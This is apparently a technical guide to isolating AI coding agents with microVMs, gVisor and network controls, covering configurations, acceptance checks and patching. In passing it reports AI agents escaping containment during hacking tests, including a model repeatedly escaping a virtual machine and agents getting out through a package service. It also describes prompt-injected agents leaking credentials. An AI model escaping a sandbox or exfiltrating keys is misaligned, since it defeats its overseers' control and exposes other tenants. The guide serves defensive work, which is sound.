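In July 2026, Red Hat tested a kernel boundary and a set of policy controls, separately and together, by running three copies of the same coding agent on one cluster. The first ran in a Kata microVM without a network policy. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, NVIDIA's policy sandbox, which combines seccomp and Landlock with a proxy. The proxy allowed connections only to the agent's model. The third ran under OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

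| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's environment variables, which can include keys, to another server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use Copy Fail to change a file seen by another container | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the Kata-based product in this test and recommends the combination. It chose one attack to suit each control, so the table shows that the controls cover different threats but not how often either threat occurs. Red Hat also ran the attack commands directly, which is a reasonable way to test a boundary but doesn't show how often a malicious message would have led the model to run them.

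A stricter sandbox policy could probably have stopped Copy Fail, though not Dirty Pipe, by blocking AF_ALG sockets, as Docker does by default. Red Hat overstates its case when it argues that a policy sandbox can't stop Copy Fail because blocking those sockets would break encryption software.

The test had no unprotected agent for comparison. Red Hat published no figures for the combination's start-up time, memory use or speed, so a builder who needs them has to measure them. The staff time needed to keep the list of permitted servers up to date may well cost more than the extra memory.

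### Where to spend the effort

An attacker who knows nothing about kernels can use a malicious web page or package to make an agent upload a file. The Kata microVM in Red Hat's test would have leaked the same data even with half its guest kernel removed. If an agent reads untrusted text and has access to anything worth stealing, closing the network and removing credentials should therefore come before any work on a custom guest kernel.

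However, the microVM shouldn't be delayed, because the egress rules and injected keys are on the host. An agent that takes over the host can switch off the rules and read the keys. On a host with many tenants, the microVM and the network controls are equally urgent. Vercel's bounty programme covered both, as well as retrieving a key that the firewall was supposed to keep outside the guest.

A ready-made microVM provides most of the kernel protection for modest effort. After that, another week spent removing options from the guest kernel will usually achieve less than a week spent securing the services the agent can still reach, which at OpenAI would have meant the package service.

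A Python calculator with no network, credentials or writable host files is an exception. It returns only an answer, so these other routes are almost closed, and the remaining risk is mostly an escape through the kernel or the VMM.

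## Choosing, testing and maintaining a configuration

A builder can choose a sandbox by answering five questions in order. The first two answers set the weakest acceptable boundary, and the other three narrow the choice among designs at least that strong.

1. **Who shares the machine?** Tenants who don't trust each other need gVisor or a microVM, because one host kernel bug can expose everyone in ordinary containers. On a machine with one user, that user's files and accounts are at risk. Software signing keys on a build server also count as a neighbour worth protecting.
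2. **How capable is the agent?** A filtered container is probably enough for an agent that only makes mistakes. An agent that reads web pages or installs packages may end up running an attacker's exploit, so it should have gVisor or a microVM between it and the host kernel. If the agent can find new vulnerabilities itself, the builder should assume that any software boundary might fail and keep valuable things off the machine. The answer can change whenever the operator switches to a newer model.
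3. **Which kernel features does it need?** A trace of real tasks gives a first answer. Bhardwaj has repeatedly seen teams try containers, gVisor or JavaScript runtimes before discovering that their agents need a complete Linux machine.
4. **Is hardware virtualization available?** Laptops and physical servers usually have it. A rented virtual machine has it only if the provider supports nested virtualization.
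5. **How much delay and memory are acceptable?** The builder should measure both on the agent's own tasks, and time the start until the first command runs.

If no design fits all five answers, the builder should change the machine, the task or the budget before accepting a weaker boundary.

| Design | Who can share the machine | Agent it suits | Kernel features | Hardware virtualization | Delay and memory |
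|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered process or container | One user, or people who trust each other | One that makes mistakes | Most of Linux, apart from what the filter refuses | No | Starts fastest, with little extra memory |
| gVisor | Many tenants | One that an attacker may steer | Enough for most coding tools, but not KVM or kernel profilers | No | Slower system calls, but idle sandboxes use little memory |
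| MicroVM | Many tenants | One that an attacker may steer | Whatever the guest kernel includes, with GPU access depending on the VMM | Yes | About an eighth of a second to boot, plus the guest's own memory |
| Unikernel | Many tenants | A fixed tool, such as a calculator | Usually one process | Yes | Milliseconds to boot, with tens of megabytes of memory |
| Dedicated machine | Nobody else | One that finds new vulnerabilities | Everything | Only for a microVM inside it | Minutes or longer to prepare, and a whole machine's memory |

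Builders should be cautious about nested virtualization. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that researchers had read 127 GB of memory on a host at the cloud provider DigitalOcean from inside a guest. The flaw affected AMD hosts with nested virtualization turned on.

Providers can also withdraw nested virtualization. The training site iximiuz Labs turned it off after a series of KVM and kernel flaws, and suspended its course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, which depended on it. A service that runs microVMs inside rented virtual machines could stop working if its provider did the same. Its operator should decide in advance whether to refuse new work or move agents to gVisor, whose default platform doesn't need KVM. The service should never fall back to ordinary containers automatically.

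Memory use can determine the choice between gVisor and microVMs if agents spend most of their time idle. Suppose a server has 240 GiB for sandboxes, and each agent uses 1 GiB while waiting for a model and 4 GiB during a build. If every microVM reserves 4 GiB, the server can hold 60. With gVisor, it can hold 120 sandboxes as long as no more than 40 are building at once. A microVM can return unused memory through a balloon device, but Bhardwaj points out that this depends on the guest's cooperation, so the host may not get the memory back when it needs it.

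### A coding agent on a laptop

Many developers run agents on their laptops without any sandbox. Prasakis asked 35 agent users who had never used one why not, and let them choose several reasons:

| Reason | Respondents, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Knew of no good options | 11 |
| Thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort | 9 |
| Considered the agent's built-in sandbox sufficient | 7 |
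| Had looked into it and found it too difficult | 4 |

Prasakis designed SideKernel around usability problems, but only four of these people had looked into sandboxes and been put off by the difficulty. Turning a sandbox on by default would probably reach more of them than making an optional one easier to use. Usability matters more for keeping people who try one. Among 33 current and former users, eight disliked having to set up their tools again, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found file sharing hard or slow. A third of the agent users in this informal survey worked in security, so sandboxes may be even rarer among other developers.

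SideKernel runs Claude Code on a Mac in a microVM with a Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project. It makes the sandbox feel like the developer's own machine, and each convenience leaves some risk:

| Convenience | How it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The project is already there | The guest can read and write the current folder on the Mac | The agent can change or delete anything in that folder |
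| Local web servers work | SideKernel makes each new port in the guest available on the Mac | A hostile agent can offer the developer a malicious service |
| The developer logs in once | A proxy on the Mac adds the Claude credentials to requests | Hostile code may still be able to use the account |
| Installed tools remain | A `save` command stores changes for later sandboxes | A malicious package may remain too |
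| The developer can cut off the network | A switch blocks everything except Claude's API | The developer can't permit just a package registry |

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 features, such as copying an image into the agent's session. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. This is weak evidence that SideKernel is as usable as Docker Sandboxes, because Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests. The comparison didn't measure security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

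Docker Sandboxes is currently the better fit for a Mac user whose agent installs packages, because it can permit individual servers and list the domains the agent looked up. SideKernel suits a developer who can install everything first and then cut off the network. With either product, a sensible configuration is:

- *Files.* Share a fresh copy of the project without passwords or private keys, and take back only a patch.
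- *Network.* Block everything except the model's API and the package registry.
- *Credentials.* Keep the model key in a proxy on the Mac, and publish code from outside the sandbox.
- *Ports.* Open them by hand where the product allows it.
- *Saved tools.* Save an image after installing known tools, and before the agent runs anything.
- *Lifetime.* Delete the sandbox after each task, and install updates for macOS and the sandbox promptly.

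On a Linux laptop, a builder can get a similar boundary from a microVM. Running gVisor through Docker takes less work. Sandlock's rules for files and networks are a reasonable minimum for developers who would otherwise use no isolation.

### A service for many tenants

Suppose a company runs coding agents for customers who can open an account with only an email address. An attacker can easily become a tenant, so every session needs a strong boundary. The agents install packages and run tests but don't need GPUs. Firecracker on physical servers, with one microVM per session, meets these requirements.

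This command starts one such microVM:

```sh
jailer --id "$ID" --uid "$VM_UID" --gid "$VM_GID" \
  --exec-file /usr/local/bin/firecracker \
  --cgroup-version 2 \
  --cgroup "cpu.max=200000 100000" \
  --cgroup "memory.max=4831838208" \
  --netns "/var/run/netns/$ID" \
  --new-pid-ns \
  -- --no-api --config-file /vm.json
```

The launcher gives each microVM on the server its own user ID. The cgroup settings limit it to two processors' worth of time and 4.5 GiB of memory, which leaves some room for Firecracker beside a 4 GiB guest. The network namespace contains only this guest's TAP device and its connection to the host's firewall. `--no-api` removes the socket that other programs could use to reconfigure the microVM, but a service that takes snapshots has to keep and protect it.

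The launcher puts `vm.json` in the jail together with the guest kernel and disk image:

```json
{
  "boot-source": {
    "kernel_image_path": "/vmlinux",
    "boot_args": "reboot=k panic=1 8250.nr_uarts=0"
  },
  "drives": [{
    "drive_id": "session_disk",
    "is_root_device": true,
    "is_read_only": false,
    "path_on_host": "/session.ext4"
  }],
  "machine-config": { "vcpu_count": 2, "mem_size_mib": 4096 },
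  "network-interfaces": [
    { "iface_id": "eth0", "host_dev_name": "tap0" }
  ]
}
```

Each session needs its own writable copy of the disk image. The last boot option turns off the serial console, but the host should still limit or discard the console's output. Firecracker's optional PCI support stays off.

The rest of the configuration belongs on the host and in the network:

- *Host kernel.* Load the required modules at startup, lock module loading, and turn off nested virtualization and SMT.
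- *Guest kernel.* Use the small configuration described earlier, without modules or AF_ALG.
- *Egress.* Drop all traffic except to a proxy, which permits the registries and APIs that the customer selected.
- *Credentials.* Add them in the proxy, with a separate narrow key for each session.
- *Placement.* Keep new and free accounts on different servers from established customers.
- *Lifetime.* End every session within eight hours, and save the customer's files outside the microVM.

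A company whose customers keep the same workspace running for weeks may do better with Cloud Hypervisor. Abdulhussein and colleagues list live migration among its features, which lets an operator move a running guest to another server. But Replit had to modify Cloud Hypervisor to make snapshots work on both physical and virtual machines, which would be a substantial commitment for a small team.

### A test of an agent's hacking ability

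A company that tests how well a model can exploit software may reward the model for breaking boundaries, often with the model's safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine, so it is unwise to run such a test on the same server as customers' work. A separate physical server is a reasonable precaution for these tests but would be excessive for most coding tasks.

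A rented virtual machine doesn't provide the same separation, because it usually shares hardware with strangers. The DigitalOcean flaw is an example of what a guest might read there. The tester should rent or set aside a whole server and configure it like this:

1. Run the agent's commands in a Firecracker microVM on the server. The agent then has to escape before it can control the server, and the attempt may trigger an alert.
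2. Run the practice targets on the same server or on a second disposable one.
3. Put the firewall on a separate device. An agent that takes over the server could turn off any firewall there.
4. Keep the harness on another machine and let it connect to the sandbox. The sandbox then never needs a connection to the model or the internet.
5. Copy the packages that the agent may need to a read-only disk before the test. A live package service gave OpenAI's agents their way out.
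6. Use accounts and keys that work only in this test, and new ones for each run. Keep the answers with the grader on a machine the agent can't reach.
7. Connect the server's management controller, a small computer that can restart the server remotely, to a network that the server can't reach.
8. Cut the network connection automatically if the firewall sees traffic to an unexpected address, and give one person on duty the authority to end the test.

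After a test, the tester should erase the server's disks and reinstall its firmware before using it for anything else. If there are signs of an escape, the tester should first copy the disks for investigators. The harness reads output that a hostile agent wrote, so the machine it runs on should hold little besides the key for the model.

A company that hires a specialist still needs to check these points. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that an outside provider, Irregular, hosted the environments in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke containment. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI itself hosted the package service. The company that starts a test should know which networks the machines can reach and who can stop them, regardless of who runs them.

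### Acceptance checks

A reviewer should inspect a running sandbox, because a configuration file can contain a setting that never took effect. Crabbox, a tool that can launch Firecracker sandboxes, once passed the guest kernel a boot option spelled `nomodules`. Linux recognizes only `nomodule`, so it ignored the option, and guests could still load modules. Crabbox's developers have corrected the spelling, but the tool's built-in health check still examines only the host's settings and files, so it wouldn't reveal a similar mistake.

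These commands cover most of the configuration for many tenants:

```sh
# On the host. PID is the VMM's process ID.
grep '^Seccomp:' /proc/$PID/task/*/status
grep -E '^(Uid|CapEff|NoNewPrivs):' /proc/$PID/status
sudo ls /proc/$PID/root/
cat /proc/sys/kernel/modules_disabled
cat /sys/module/kvm_*/parameters/nested
cat /sys/devices/system/cpu/smt/control

# Inside the sandbox
uname -r
ls /dev
cat /proc/modules
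curl --max-time 5 https://test.example.net
```

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Active filters | `2` for every thread |
| The VMM's privileges | A user ID used by no other microVM, only zeros for capabilities, and `1` for `NoNewPrivs` |
| Files the VMM can see | Only the contents of its jail |
| Host modules | `1`, which means that nobody can load more |
| Nested virtualization | `0` or `N` |
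| SMT | `forceoff` or `notsupported`, since root can reverse a plain `off` |
| Kernel version in the sandbox | The guest kernel's version |
| Devices in the sandbox | No `kvm`, GPU or unexpected disk |
| Guest modules | No such file, if the builder left out module support |
| Blocked egress | No connection, and no trace of one in the test server's log |

Checking only the first thread's filter can be misleading. In Cloud Hypervisor, every thread except the first has a filter, and another program might filter only its first thread.

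The kernel version helps detect a silent fallback to a weaker runtime. In tests by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, a container showed the same version as the host, while gVisor showed `4.19.0-gvisor`. The number of devices is less useful by itself, because most of the 116 to 170 devices in each of the three microVMs lead only to the guest kernel. gVisor had 15 devices and the container had 268.

A kernel version string doesn't prove that a sandbox has its own kernel, because host and guest may run the same release. The reviewer should also find the VMM process on the host and confirm that it belongs to the sandbox. On Kubernetes, a pod with a misspelled runtime name normally fails to start, but a pod with no runtime name can still start. The cluster should therefore reject any agent's pod that doesn't name the intended runtime.

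The reviewer should test egress in several ways, because one failed web request doesn't prove that it is closed. The reviewer should run a server outside the network and try to reach it from inside the sandbox by name, by IPv4 and IPv6 address, over UDP, and through name lookups that contain test data. Other targets should include neighbouring sandboxes, the host's own services and the cloud provider's metadata address, which can expose credentials. The reviewer should also check that a request to a permitted server succeeds, because a broken network could make the other requests fail even without a working firewall.

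The reviewer can test the checks by running them in an ordinary container with open network access. If the checks pass there, they would also miss a real fallback. An operator should run the quick checks whenever a sandbox starts, and all the checks after any change to the kernel, VMM or image.

### What audits and bounties can establish

A successful attack proves that a specific configuration had a flaw, but a failed one proves much less, and how much depends on what the testers tried, how long they had and what they left out. The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, for instance, assumes one operator running untrusted code on its own servers. It excludes attacks between tenants, side channels and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. Its results are therefore useful for a laptop or an internal service but omit much of what matters to a service with many tenants.

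Vercel required a live demonstration, paid for only one report per underlying flaw, and published a list of known problems that wouldn't qualify. These rules keep out speculative reports and ensure that each payment is for a new, demonstrated flaw. They also give researchers little reason to report a weakness they can't yet exploit, even though an attacker might later combine it with something else.

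Smalley reported that AIR's flaw in Vercel's network filter became public about six weeks after the contest closed, although the contest had covered the filter. Even a contest with a large prize may therefore miss a flaw in a component it covers, especially if it lasts only two weeks.

A passed test also goes out of date. *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) notes that Firecracker had withstood a similar test only a month before PwnEscape. An audit report should record the date, the software versions, the configuration, where the attacker started and how many hours the testers spent. An operator should repeat the test after a major change to the software or configuration, or when much more capable models become available.

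Customers of a hosted service can't run most of the host checks, so they have to ask the provider. E2B suggests asking container-based providers whether they have patched every host kernel and how long customers were exposed. Customers should ask microVM providers, including E2B, the same questions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov couldn't determine which Firecracker version E2B's cloud service used.

### Patching as part of the design

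An operator can estimate how long known flaws leave a host exposed with a simple calculation:

exposed days per year = number of relevant flaws × days each one stays open

Suppose that four relevant host flaws become public each year and that the exposed periods don't overlap. If the operator takes 14 days to fix each one, the host is exposed for 56 days, or about 15% of the year. At 3 days each, the total falls to 12 days, or about 3%.

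Four flaws a year may be too low for a microVM host in 2026. Antipov (2026) reported Januscape in July in *16 лет в коде*, PwnEscape followed in October, and the AMD flaw became public in November. The AMD flaw didn't affect hosts with nested virtualization turned off, which shows one benefit of disabling unused features. The count for a container host would also have to include flaws such as Copy Fail.

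The calculation covers only the time after a flaw becomes public. Januscape had been in KVM for 16 years before it was disclosed, and faster patching can't shorten the time before disclosure.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found almost no delay between coordinated disclosures and fixes from the sandbox projects they studied, but products built on those projects were often much slower to adopt new versions. Arrakis, for example, still used a Cloud Hypervisor release it had adopted more than 471 days earlier. A builder should therefore check which versions a product installs and how often its developers update them.

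Distributions can be slow to ship kernel fixes. On November 21, fixed kernels existed for the AMD flaw, but Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026). In the meantime, operators could close the hole by changing one KVM module setting. KVM reads that setting when its module loads, so a server with locked modules has to restart for the change to take effect. Operators therefore need a tested way to empty and restart servers, even for a settings change.

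**Short sandbox lifetimes** make this much faster. The operator stops sending new sessions to a server, waits for the existing ones to end, and then updates it. Suppose the service can spare a tenth of its servers at a time:

| Longest permitted session | Time to empty all ten groups |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10 days |
| 8 hours | 80 hours, or just over 3 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours |

These are illustrative upper limits that exclude the restarts. A service with 24-hour sessions would miss a three-day target even if the fix were ready immediately, unless it could interrupt sessions or empty more servers at once.

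**Live migration** lets operators patch a host without waiting for sessions to end. The host copies a running guest's memory to a patched server, pauses the guest briefly, and resumes it there. The two servers need compatible processors and VMM versions. The guest keeps its old kernel and any malicious code already running in it.

Bhardwaj describes the simpler alternative of saving the sandbox's disk and starting a new microVM from it on another server. Running programs stop, but the new microVM can boot a patched guest kernel. In Bhardwaj's design, the save command can return before the upload finishes, so the operator must confirm that the saved disk is complete before shutting down the old server.

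Images need updates, just as servers do. When a certificate authority was compromised in October 2026, Replit removed it from its base images and automatically applied the fix to 95% of customers' published applications. Fixes for Node.js still required customers to republish their applications (Kennedy, 2026, *Security vulnerabilities across the internet*). An agent service has to rebuild its disk images and snapshots after each relevant fix and delete the old ones.

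Some public fixes, including two in the GPT-5.6-Cyber test, carry no security label at first. If an operator waits for an advisory that appears 30 days after such a fix, then takes 3 days to install the fix, attackers who read the code changes have had 33 days to use the flaw. Installing every stable kernel and VMM update within a week would reduce this to at most 7 days. Frequent updates can introduce new faults, so each should go first to a few servers that run the acceptance checks and a sample of real agent tasks. Urgent fixes can go through the same steps within hours.
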